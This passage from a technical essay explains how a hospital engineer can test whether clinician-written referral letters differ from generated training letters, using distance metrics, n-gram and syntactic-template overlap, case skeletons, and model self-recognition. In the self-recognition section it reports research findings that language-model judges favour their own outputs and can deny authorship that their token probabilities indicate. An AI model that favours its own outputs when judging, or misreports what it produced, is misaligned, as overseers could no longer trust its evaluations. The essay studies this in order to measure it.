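This supports the concern about generated test sets, with two reservations. Bugs in programs differ from shortcuts in a trained model. Also, a language model wrote SAGA's tests too, so the improvement came from the human material it was given rather than from human authorship. A hospital might get part of the benefit of expert-written cases by giving a generator notes on the mistakes that clinicians and earlier models have made.

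### Testing single letters

Coverage is a poor guide to individual letters because an unusual letter gets a large neighbourhood. If the example on the line also had a clinician's letter at 40, the nearest other clinician's letter would be at 13, so the new letter's neighbourhood would have a radius of 27 and contain the generated letter at 30. The new letter would count as covered, even though it is the most unusual of the five. Letters like this may be the ones the hospital most wants to identify.

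A *conformal p-value* solves this by comparing every letter with the same standard. The engineer measures the distance from each fresh generated letter to its nearest neighbour among the 10,000 training letters. These distances form the calibration set, and they show how far new output from the generator usually lies from the old. She then measures the same distance for a clinician's letter. With n calibration letters,

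p = (1 + number of calibration letters at least as far away) / (n + 1)

If the generator had written the letter, its distance would be equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, so a p-value of 5 percent or less would occur at most 5 percent of the time. This holds for any embedding, so a poor one doesn't cause extra false alarms, though it makes the test miss unusual letters.

With 200 calibration letters, the lowest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, which a clinician's letter gets if it lies farther out than all of them. That would be low enough if the hospital were testing one letter, but it is testing 200. At a threshold of 5 percent, it would flag about ten of them even if the generator had written them all.

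The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the share of false alarms among the flagged letters. To hold it to 10 percent on average, the engineer sorts the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which the i-th value is at most

i × 0.10 / 200 = 0.0005 × i

She then flags the first i letters. The p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set, but the procedure remains valid under this kind of dependence.

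The smallest possible p-value, 1/201, is just below 0.0005 × 10, so the procedure flags either no letters or at least ten. It flags ten if all ten lie beyond every calibration letter, or twenty if, for each of the twenty, at most one calibration letter lies as far out. If only two letters describe a condition that the generator never mentions, as in an earlier example, the procedure will miss them however far away they are.

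With 2,000 calibration letters, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,001, just below 0.0005, so a single letter can be flagged. In general, the minimum number of calibration letters is (number of tests ÷ permitted share of false alarms) − 1, which is 1,999 here. The larger set adds very little work for the hospital, because the generator, not the clinicians, writes all the extra letters.

The engineer can also look for letters that lie suspiciously close to the training set, because a clinician may have adapted them from generated letters.

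### What the embedding may not register

A letter can be an ordinary distance from the synthetic letters and still be the kind of test the hospital needs. Embeddings tend to capture what a text is about, so two letters about chest pain will probably lie close together even if one opens with the pain and the other mentions it after a paragraph on blood pressure tablets. The 60 letters with a late symptom would then all count as covered.

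The engineer can check this by moving the alarming symptom to the end of some generated letters, as with the classifier, and measuring how far their embeddings shift. If the shift is 0.01 and neighbouring letters are usually 0.06 apart, she can't tell from distances where the symptom appears. In that case, she could embed only the first sentence of each letter.

She should also compare urgent letters only with generated urgent letters. An urgent letter that opens with long-standing conditions may have a routine generated letter as its nearest neighbour. It would then look familiar in a pooled comparison, although a model that classifies letters by their resemblance to its training letters would probably label it routine.

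The nearest letter can also be hardly nearer than the rest when an embedding has many dimensions. Suppose an embedding has 768 numbers that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The straight-line distance between two random letters is about 39.2, and 95 percent of pairs are between about 37 and 41 apart.

If one of the 768 numbers records the symptom's position, and the clinicians' letters differ from the generated ones by five standard deviations on it, a classifier using only that number would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Yet the typical distance between a clinician's letter and a generated one would rise only from 39.2 to 39.5. The problem is milder in a real embedding because its numbers are correlated, but a classifier trained on the embeddings may still detect a difference that isn't apparent from distances.

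The result also depends on the embedding model. Naeem and colleagues found that image embeddings learned from ordinary photographs gave misleading results on handwritten digits and sound spectrograms. Embeddings from an untrained network with random weights worked better on these images. An embedding model trained on web text may likewise handle clinical abbreviations badly, so the engineer should repeat the comparison with a second model.

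### Criticism of the metrics and a proposed repair

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that all current measures of this type are flawed. They tested six pairs of measures, including precision with recall and density with coverage, on simple artificial data where the right answer is known. Coverage passed 5 of 14 checks, and no measure with the same role passed more than 7.

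Some of the failures are directly relevant to the hospital's problem. None of the measures reliably detected a large difference in one dimension when many others were identical. In a test with two distributions that overlapped by 20 percent, no measure had stabilized at 1,000 points from each, and many were still changing at around 10,000. The hospital has only 200 expert-written letters. Räisä and colleagues conclude that these measures can't show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, though they concede that an imperfect measure can still be useful.

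This criticism doesn't apply to the comparison of 0.35 with 0.97, because the expected value is for exactly these sample sizes, so the comparison is good evidence that the two sets differ. But as the scattered generator showed, 0.35 doesn't prove that 65 percent of the hospital's letters lie outside the generator's distribution.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, offer a reply to the criticism. Ordinary coverage counts a neighbourhood as covered if it contains a single generated letter, so it reacts slowly when a generator gets worse. If half of the 200 generated letters were pages of random characters, the expected coverage would drop only from 0.97 to 0.87. *Clipped coverage* counts how many generated letters each neighbourhood contains, up to a maximum of k:

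raw score = (1/N) Σ_i min( (number of generated letters in the neighbourhood of x_i) / k, 1 )

For identical distributions with k = 5 and equal samples, the raw score averages about 0.75, because many neighbourhoods contain fewer than five generated letters by chance. Salvy and colleagues therefore calculate the score to expect when some share of the generated items is useless and the rest are perfect. They use the result to convert the raw score into a scale on which 0.4 means "as good as 40 percent perfect items and 60 percent useless ones". This separates the two generators even with 200 letters each:

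| Generator | Coverage, 200 generated letters | Coverage, 10,000 generated letters | Clipped coverage, 200 generated letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.35 | 0.35 | about 0.35 |
| Scattered | 0.35 | over 0.99 | about 0.09 |

*Clipped density* limits how much any one item can contribute to the density score. If three generated items score 1.5, 1.5 and 0, ordinary density averages them to a perfect 1, which hides the bad item. Clipped density caps each score at 1, so the average falls to 0.67. It also shrinks the neighbourhoods of outliers to the median radius.

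Salvy and colleagues tested the measures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by replacing more and more of the synthetic set with noise. Clipped coverage was the only coverage measure that fell in proportion to the noise. They report that their two measures also do well on the artificial checks by Räisä and colleagues, but acknowledge that such tests are not exhaustive.

For the hospital, clipped coverage is probably a better summary than ordinary coverage. But it doesn't shrink the neighbourhoods of unusual letters, so conformal p-values are still the better way to find those letters. Salvy and colleagues also consider it an open question which embedding model is best for such comparisons.

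## Shared wording, sentence patterns and case structure

Overlap checks compare features a clinician can see, from shared phrases to sentence grammar and the way a letter builds its case. A distance score, such as 0.18 from the nearest generated letter, doesn't tell her what makes the two letters alike. Grammar and case structure matter more than shared phrases for shortcuts, because a shortcut can still work on a generated letter that a clinician has reworded.

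Some overlap is unavoidable at every level, since all the letters are in English and about patients. The baseline is the overlap between letters by different clinicians who wrote without seeing each other's letters or the generated ones.

### Shared wording

An *n-gram* is a sequence of n consecutive words, though some tools count tokens or characters instead. The n-gram overlap of a letter with a set of other letters is

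overlap = (n-grams in the letter that occur anywhere in the set) / (all n-grams in the letter)

Suppose a clinician writes "He gives a three week history of chest pain on climbing stairs", and the only letter in the set reads "She has a three week history of chest pain at rest". The clinician's sentence has 12 words and therefore eight 5-grams. Three of them also occur in the other sentence: "a three week history of", "three week history of chest" and "week history of chest pain". The overlap is 3/8, or 38 percent, but it depends heavily on n:

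| n | n-grams in the clinician's sentence | Also in the generated one | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Two texts can share a short sequence of words simply because both use ordinary English and medical vocabulary, but they rarely share a long one unless somebody copied. Developers who search training data for copies of test questions therefore prefer to match long sequences. OpenAI used 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4 (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*). The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open language models, raised their tool's default from 5 tokens to 8. The developers of *MixtureVitae* (2025), a training data set, used 13 words, but first deleted common words such as "the" and filtered out boilerplate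 and exam instructions.

Checks for shared wording need a threshold. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts each test item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and counts the share that occur in the training data. An item is "clean" below 20 percent, "dirty" at 80 percent or more, and "suspicious" in between. Such thresholds suit a search for near-complete copies, but they could miss a test case in which a clinician borrowed two sentences from a generated letter.

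The hospital can use its baseline instead. Suppose that, on average, 12 percent of the 5-grams in a clinician's letter also appear in a pool of 180 letters by colleagues, and 4 percent appear in a pool of 180 generated letters. The clinicians then share wording that the generator lacks, though it may be only a standard greeting. The two pools must be the same size, as with nearest-neighbour distance.

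Overlap among the generated letters would be a poor baseline, because language models repeat themselves so much that almost any group of human writers would look original by comparison. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared about eight million words each of model and human text, and found that distinct 4-grams made up 69 percent of all 4-grams in the model text and 89 percent in the human text. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) found that texts by one model on the same prompt were more alike in wording than texts by different people.

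### What a match proves, and what its absence doesn't

A long match usually means that the two letters have a common source or that both use a stock phrase. The clinician may have worked from generated examples, or both letters may follow a textbook case that the language model learned from. Yang and colleagues give an example of stock phrasing, in which an overlap search matched two different algebra questions because both offered the answers "True, True", "False, False" and so on in the same order.

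The engineer can tell these explanations apart by searching for the phrase in letters by other clinicians. "A three week history of chest pain" will appear in many of them. If a twelve-word description of a patient's garden appears in only one clinician's letter and one generated letter, it almost certainly has a common source.

Finding no match is much weaker evidence than finding one. Yang and colleagues had a language model reword or translate exam questions, then mixed 100 pairs of an original and its new version with 100 pairs of unrelated questions. They scored several search methods by F1, which is 1 if a method finds every matching pair and flags nothing else, and 0 if it finds none. A search for shared 10-word sequences scored 0 on all the reworded and translated questions, partly because their procedure discarded rewordings that an overlap search could still detect.

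Embedding searches did better, but their scores varied widely. One embedding model scored at least 0.80 on reworded English questions and at most 0.18 on Chinese translations. A multilingual model scored 0.93 or more on every set except reworded questions about American history, where it scored 0.11. Yang and colleagues point out that no single similarity threshold suits all subjects, because unrelated questions are much more alike in some subjects than in others.

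They also trained Llama 2 13B on reworded test questions. Its accuracy on the originals rose from 54.8 to 85.9 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from 28.7 to 95.3 percent on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The MMLU training went through the questions 16 times, so the effect may usually be smaller.

Their own method uses embeddings to retrieve the training items most similar to a test question, then has GPT-4 judge whether any of them is a reworded version of it. It scored 0.94 or higher on all the exam sets. They also applied it to CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, and found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a well-known programming test. A generator can evidently reproduce published test items without being asked to. If the hospital's clinicians adapt published case reports,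 the generator may have learned from the same ones.

More recent filters have the same weakness. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for items that share a test problem's logic, whatever their wording. They counted an item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. They found duplicates of every problem in one programming test and of 76 percent of the problems in another. No standard filter they tried would have removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

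They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by just as much on the other half, which had no duplicates in the training data. Training on items that were only close in embedding space made almost no difference. Accuracy on a related test stayed flat, but this is weak evidence that the gain was specific to MuSR, because Olmo 3 was near chance on that test.

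Both halves of MuSR have the same origin, so the second half is comparable to a fresh sample from the hospital's generator. A model can do better on that half by learning how one source constructs its problems. The engineer therefore needs to know whether the clinicians construct their cases the way the generator does. She can't learn this by counting shared phrases.

### Sentence patterns

"A dull ache in the left arm" and "a new lump under the right jaw" share only two words, but they have the same sequence of parts of speech: article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) call such a sequence a *template* if it occurs at least τ times in a collection of texts. They choose τ to suit the size of the collection and consider sequences of four to eight words.

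Their software labels every word with one of 36 parts of speech, lists the 100 most frequent sequences of a given length and finds the passages that match them. In a collection of film-review summaries, the rarest sequence on the list occurred four times. The researchers then calculated the share of texts with at least one template. For templates of six words, nine models and the human authors compared as follows:

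| Type of text | Models, on average | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of film reviews | 95% | 46.4% |
| News summaries | 89.6% | 36.0% |
| Reviews of medical evidence | 88.3% | 83.3% |

Longer texts have more chances to contain a template, which explains part of the gap. Per word, the human film summaries had 0.040 templates, GPT-4o's 0.041 and Mistral-7B's 0.043, though Llama-3-70B's had 0.151. The news summaries are better evidence of a gap, because all nine models' summaries had between 0.024 and 0.042 templates per word, while the human summaries had 0.013. The engineer should therefore compare rates per word, or letters of similar length.

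She probably can't remove the templates by making the generator choose words more randomly. Shaib and colleagues had one model, OLMo-7B, summarize the film reviews under eight combinations of sampling settings, and between 95.8 and 97.8 percent of the summaries still contained a template. About three quarters of the model's templates were also common in its original training data.

A pattern can be frequent in generated text without being an artifact. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) collected 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction by three language models. The models wrote from instructions based on published paragraphs, so the researchers could compare the results with the originals. Of the 50 most common templates in the model-written paragraphs, 15 were less frequent in the human-written ones. The engineer should look for artifacts among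 patterns like those 15 and can ignore patterns that clinicians use just as often.

Newer models may be even more uniform. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of language models with *New York Times* articles from two different years. The newspaper's English had changed little, but the newer models used less varied grammar than the older ones, and their vocabulary had narrowed even more.

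Models can also use sentence patterns as shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 models on simple facts, such as which country a city is in, using a different sentence pattern for each kind of fact. The 7-billion-parameter model then completed 92 percent of the facts correctly in their usual pattern and 51 percent in a pattern used for another kind. When the researchers replaced key words in the usual pattern with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 90 percent of the time.

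Generated letters are unlikely to tie one pattern to one answer so strictly. But the engineer can extract templates separately from the urgent and routine generated letters. She can then treat any pattern common in only one group as a possible shortcut, as she would with length.

### Reducing a case to its skeleton

A *skeleton* describes how a case works without its wording. For referral letters it could have five slots: the setting, the complication that prompts the letter, the decisive clue, a distractor that points towards the wrong answer, and the right answer. Suppose the generator writes:

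"Mr Hall, 66, has passed blood in his urine twice this month without any pain. He takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat and blames the tablets."

A clinician writes:

"Fresh bleeding from the back passage for six weeks and looser motions than usual in this retired teacher of 70. She puts it down to her old piles."

These letters share no 5-gram, and not even two consecutive words. But their skeletons match:

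| Slot | Generated letter | Clinician's letter | Common description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Man of 66 | Woman of 70 | Older patient at the family doctor's |
| Complication | Blood in the urine | Bleeding from the bowel | Bleeding |
| Decisive clue | No pain | Looser motions | Detail that makes cancer more likely |
| Distractor | Warfarin | Old piles | Patient's own harmless explanation |
| Right answer | Urgent | Urgent | Urgent |

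Both letters also give the clue in the first sentence and the distractor in the second. The first-sentence rule gives the correct answer for both, so the clinician's letter can't expose it. Splitting phrases into separate training and test groups, as Antunes and colleagues do, would not separate these two letters either.

The match depends on how broad the categories are. If the coders distinguish bladder from bowel, the complications count as different. The hospital should choose the categories in advance, with the suspected shortcuts in mind. For the first-sentence rule, the categories must record the position of the clue, but the organ hardly matters. Very fine categories make matches rare regardless of who wrote the letters. Four options for each of the first four slots and two for the answer give 512 possible skeletons, more than there are letters.

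Yang and colleagues found a similar case in GSM-8K, where a training problem and a test problem about the ages of three relatives differed in little more than names and numbers. They left open whether this should count as contamination.

### Repeated plots in stories by language models

The closest published methods come from research on fiction. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 100 continuations of the opening of a Kafka story, in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. None resembled Kafka's ending, in which the policeman tells the man to give up and turns away. In 50 of the continuations, the policeman told the man to take the second left, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

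To measure such repetition, they cut a story off at some point and have a language model write 20 alternative continuations. GPT-4 then judges how many contain something like the next part of the original plot, ignoring names and other details. If p is the share that do, the score for that part of the story is a weighted average of −log p over different cut-off points. Early cut-offs count more, because a plot element that recurs when the model knows only the opening is especially predictable. Across 100 stories and plot summaries, human-written plots scored clearly higher than those by GPT-4 and Llama 3, which means that elements of the human plots recurred less often.

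The method seems to measure more than wording. In a small sample of 20 pairs of plot segments, GPT-4's judgments had a correlation of 0.85 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity and 0.23 for an n-gram measure.

The engineer could adapt this by giving the generator the first sentence of a clinician's letter and having it complete the letter 20 times. If 12 completions contain the clinician's decisive clue, the generator would probably write such a letter on its own. If none does, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent. The result is only indirect evidence about the 10,000 training letters, because adding the sentence changes the prompt and so creates a different generator.

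D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, used a method closer to comparing skeletons. They took 44 story prompts and human-written stories for them from an online forum, and had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, write stories for the same prompts. GPT-5 reduced every story to its themes, actions and outcomes, and an embedding model determined which of two stories was closer to a third. When the third story was by a model, another story by the same model was closer than a story from elsewhere 80 to 90 percent of the time for most models. When the third story was by a person, another human story was closer than a model's story only 30.8 percent of the time. Telling the models to write something as different as possible from the earlier stories had little effect.

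Settings and characters recur as well. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) report that 11 words, including the name Elias and words for lighthouses and clockmakers, turn up in 88.3 percent of 20,000 stories by four current models. But they used only five prompts. A generator that receives a different diagnosis and patient profile for every letter should produce more varied cases, although it may still structure them the same way.

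### Who codes the skeletons

At least two clinicians who wrote none of the letters should code them independently, without knowing which ones the generator wrote. The style will often give this away, so the categories should leave little room for interpretation. For each slot, the engineer can measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

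Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two clinicians agree in 86 of 100 letters on whether the clue comes early or late. If each clinician calls half the letters early, p_e is 0.50 and κ is 0.72. If each calls 80 percent of them early, p_e rises to 0.68 and κ falls to 0.56.

Agreement on plots varies between published studies. Two groups of annotators working for D K and Hatzel agreed on 86 percent of 100 comparisons between stories. The four judges in the study by Xu and colleagues reached only 0.33 on a version of kappa for several judges. In an example from Chakrabarty and colleagues, two professional writers marked exactly the same phrase as a fault, but one labelled it a cliché and the other redundant exposition. The researchers consider both labels correct. The hospital's instructions should therefore include a rule for details that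 fit two slots.

Coding errors make letters look more different than they are. If two coders agree on each of five slots 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on the whole skeleton 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Many letters with the same structure would then seem not to match. The baseline partly corrects for this, because the same errors also reduce the measured overlap between clinicians.

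The 10,000 training letters are too many to code by hand, but a language model could code them if clinicians check a sample. Spiesberger and colleagues compared their model's labels with their own on 190 pairs. The model identified at least 96 percent of the exact or equivalent pairs and wrongly flagged at most 5.5 percent of the unrelated ones. It did worse on partial matches, missing 30.4 percent of them for one of the two programming tests. With a similar miss rate, the hospital would underestimate how many of its clinicians' letters have a counterpart in the training data.

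### How much overlap is proper

An expert might object that real cases share structure for good reasons. Unexplained bleeding in an older patient is urgent whoever writes the letter, and referral letters follow conventions. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues found a template in 83.3 percent of the human-written reviews of medical evidence they examined. If the hospital rejected every letter whose structure the generator also uses, it would be left with unusual letters, and a model might fail on them for reasons that have little to do with the work it will be used for.

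I think the objection is right, and it is why independent experts are used as the baseline. But the engineer has to calculate the overlap carefully. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that human authors differed more from one another in their grammar than from a model, so the model looked like an average author. The 30.8 percent that D K and Hatzel found for human stories shows a similar pattern in plots. An average clinician could likewise resemble the generator more than she resembles her colleagues, even if the generator never writes most kinds of letter that clinicians write.

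Suppose 30 percent of the clinicians' letters have skeleton A, and 70 other skeletons account for 1 percent each. The generator uses only A. A random letter by a clinician then matches a random generated letter 30 percent of the time, but matches a random letter by another clinician only about 10 percent of the time (0.3² + 70 × 0.01² = 0.097). By this pairwise measure, the clinicians' letters are closer to the generated letters than to each other, even though 70 percent of the clinicians' letters have skeletons the generator never uses.

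The engineer should instead count how many of the clinicians' letters have at least one match in each pool. With 180 letters in each pool, 30 percent would have a match among the generated letters and about 89 percent among the colleagues' letters. The structures that the generator lacks are therefore ones that several clinicians use independently.

The hospital should keep the letters that match and report the trained model's accuracy on them separately. If the skeletons record where the clue appears, the engineer can also pick out the 60 letters in the earlier example that mention the alarming symptom late, and see that Model B does no better than chance on them.

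## Asking the generator whether it wrote the case

Instead of comparing the letters herself, the engineer can use the language model inside the generator to judge whether it wrote them. She can put three different questions to it:

- "Did you write this?" The model reads one letter and answers yes or no.
- "Which of these two did you write?" The model reads a clinician's letter and a generated one, and picks one of them.
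- "How probable is this text under you?" The engineer doesn't ask this in words. She runs the letter through the model and records the probability that it gives to each token.

The first two questions test *self-recognition*, a model's ability to tell text it wrote from text by others. The model can't answer them from memory, because a new conversation contains no record of earlier ones. Within a single conversation, the model can use more than the text. In one experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), researchers inserted the unrelated word "bread" into an answer by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the model then called it an accident. If they had artificially activated the concept of bread inside the model beforehand, it accepted the word as intended. The model was evidently using traces of its own earlier processing. A letter pasted into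 a new conversation comes with no such traces, so the model can judge only from the text.

### Conflicting results on self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one written by the model being tested and the other by another model or a person. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5 percent of the time, and all three models did best when a person had written the other summary. The paper also showed the models one summary at a time and asked whether they had written it. Only GPT-4 had any real success at this, and even GPT-4 rarely answered yes. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer yes regardless of who had written the summary.

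The study also found that the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them when judging quality. Panickssery and colleagues used extra training to change how well the models recognized their own summaries, which raised GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90 percent accuracy, and self-preference rose and fell with recognition. They acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. Either way, the hospital shouldn't use the generator's language model to decide which of the clinicians' letters are good enough for the test, because it may favor the ones most like its own.

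Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, reached a more negative conclusion. They had ten models write "security questions", whose answers were supposed to help a model recognize itself. All ten models answered the questions, and each then tried to pick out its own answer from two, three or five. None did so consistently. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 percent of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30 percent of the time, as one would expect if both models usually picked the better answer. The overall pattern was the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred.

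If the hospital showed the generator a polished letter it had generated and a terse one by a clinician, and asked which it wrote, the generator might answer correctly by picking the more polished one. That would show that the letters differ in polish, which the engineer could have learned from an ordinary classifier.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested a small chat model and the base model that Meta had trained further to make it, which had learned only to continue text. When shown one of its own texts beside a human one, the chat model could tell which was its own in all four collections of texts. However, its texts were usually longer, and it was using length as a cue. After the researchers cut all texts to the same length, it could still tell its own texts from human ones, but it mostly lost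 the ability to tell them from other chat models' texts.

They also showed the model one text at a time and checked how often it gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human one. The chat model did so in 52.3 to 65.8 percent of cases, depending on the collection, and the base model in 48.5 to 50.3 percent, which is chance. Even the chat model's result would be ambiguous for the hospital, because a model that can tell its own text from human text, but not from other models' text, is only detecting that a chatbot wrote it.

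*Know Thyself?*, by Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), tested whether ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, could tell if they had written a given text. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would have been 90 percent accurate. The models averaged 82.1 percent accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72.3 percent on texts of about 500 words. GPT-5 and three others almost never answered "yes," while GLM-4.5 did so for nearly half of the texts. When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10 and 11 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7 percent of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these had written only 40 percent of the texts.

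A later study, *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026), explains much of the disagreement. It tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and computer code, and found that the results depended heavily on the type of text and on how the models were asked. Models found it easier to pick out their own text from a pair than to judge whether they had written a single text. When given pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right at least about 80 percent of the time on every type of text, but most models were close to chance on single texts.

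Quality again strongly influenced the results, since models did well against weaker models and badly against stronger ones. St. Amand and colleagues therefore estimated how accurate each model would be against an opponent with the same rating on a public leaderboard. The estimates averaged 59.9 percent for pairs and 54.0 percent for single texts, so quality doesn't fully explain the results. All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the texts were written by people, so the hospital can't use these figures to judge how well its own generator would recognize clinicians' letters.

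### Training a model to recognize its text

St. Amand and colleagues also trained three models to recognize their own text. Recognition usually improved on other types of text and with other ways of asking too. But they could also train a model to identify another model's text as its own. After GPT-OSS 20B was trained to do this with texts by a Qwen model, it ranked the Qwen model's answers 1.14 places higher on average when it acted as a judge. A model trained this way is a classifier that has learned whatever labels it was given. If the engineer trained the generator's language model on letters of known origin, she would be running the classifier two-sample test again with a much larger classifier.

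*Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) improved the answers without further training. The researchers recorded the internal activity of three open models as they read texts of known origin, and found directions in that activity characteristic of each source. For a new text, the method measures which source's directions better fit the model's activity, then alters that activity so that the model gives the matching answer. Average accuracy on single texts rose from 39–49 percent to 66–88 percent.

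The attribution comes from the measurement, and the model only repeats it. Still, the experiment suggests that a model's internal activity can be used to tell its own text from human text even when its answers can't. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on its own and human texts rose from 46.15 to 99.50 percent. The hospital could do this only with a model whose internal activity it can access.

### The value of a denial

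If the generator's language model answers "no" to all 200 of the clinicians' letters, that offers little reassurance, because a model like GPT-5 in *Know Thyself?* would also answer "no" to nearly all of its own. In one case, GPT-5's written reasoning was that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain.

The value of a denial depends on how often the model claims letters from each source. Write c_G for the share of generated letters that it claims and c_E for the share of expert-written letters that it claims. Bayes' rule then gives

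odds of expert authorship after "no" = odds before × (1 − c_E) / (1 − c_G)

If the generator answers "yes" for 5 percent of its own letters and 1 percent of the experts', a "no" multiplies the odds that an expert wrote the letter by 0.99/0.95, or 1.04. That raises a 50 percent chance to 51 percent. A "yes" would be stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the generator wrote the letter by 0.05/0.01, or 5.

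| Own letters claimed | Experts' letters claimed | "No" multiplies the odds of an expert by | "Yes" multiplies the odds of the generator by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1.04 | 5 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.8 | 5 |
| 60% | 55% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 9 |

Even if the model never claimed an expert's letter, the factor in the first row would be only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. A denial can't be strong evidence that an expert wrote a letter unless the model usually claims its own letters.

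The engineer therefore has to measure both rates before she interprets any answers, and she has to do it on referral letters, because St. Amand and colleagues found such large differences between types of text. The fresh generated sample supplies letters that the generator certainly wrote. She also needs letters that clinicians certainly wrote, such as 50 written in a supervised session. She can't use the 200 test letters if she doesn't yet know whether a chatbot helped with some of them. An estimate from only 50 letters will be rough. Even if there are no false positives among them, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 6 percent.

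A weak question can still reveal a difference between whole sets. With the rates in the first row, the model would claim about 10 of 200 generated letters and 2 of 200 expert-written ones. If it were equally likely to claim letters from either source, a split this uneven would occur only about 4 percent of the time. But its answer about any one letter is almost no evidence of that letter's source.

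The engineer can get more information from the same question by recording the probability of "yes" instead of the answer. A model that never outputs "yes" may still assign it a probability of 4 percent for its own letters and 1 percent for the clinicians'. She can then set the cutoff using the letters of known origin. She should also ask each question twice, swapping the order of the letters or the meaning of the answer options. When Panickssery and colleagues asked models which of two summaries was better, swapping the order changed GPT-4's choice in 25 percent of cases and Llama 2's in 89 percent.

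Another approach is to give the model examples. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on continuations of short openings, written either by the model itself or by humans. Each model first saw two texts by different authors, labeled entity 1 and entity 2. In one task it had to say which entity it was, and in the other it had to match a new pair of texts to the same two entities. A model can do the second task by comparing styles, without recognizing itself. That would be enough for the hospital, which only needs to know whether the letters differ.

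### How probable a letter is under the generator

The third question avoids the model's reluctance to claim text, because the model never has to give an answer. For a letter with T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the engineer computes the average log-probability:

(1/T) Σ_t log₂ q(x_t | prompt, x₁ … x_{t−1})

Reversing the sign of this value gives the letter's average surprise in bits per token. Raising 2 to that power gives the letter's *perplexity*, so an average surprise of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tests a classifier based on a model's internal activity and uses perplexity as the baseline because computing it takes only one model.

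Some evidence suggests that these probabilities are more informative than the answers. Ackerman and Panickssery found that human texts had clearly higher perplexity than the chat model's own texts in all four collections. In most comparisons, perplexity would have been a better guide to authorship than the model's answers, which were barely correlated with it.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured a related quantity, how uncertain a model is about the next token while it reads a text. They had five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. A base model was almost equally certain when reading its chat version's text and other models' text. The researchers also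 found that models use a different mechanism to report explicitly that someone else wrote part of their answer than the one behind this change in certainty, so a model can deny writing a text even when its next-token probabilities indicate that it did.

The engineer should score letters under the generator's real prompt, because a letter that is likely under one prompt may be very unlikely under another. That prompt may have included a patient profile for each generated letter, such as "woman of 58, chest pain, takes warfarin", but the clinicians' letters have no such profiles. Scoring only the generated letters with profiles would make the clinicians' letters look more surprising, even if they were no more unusual. She can have a separate program extract a profile from every letter in both sets, and put these profiles into the original prompt. Reusing the generated letters' original profiles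 would give those letters an unfair advantage.

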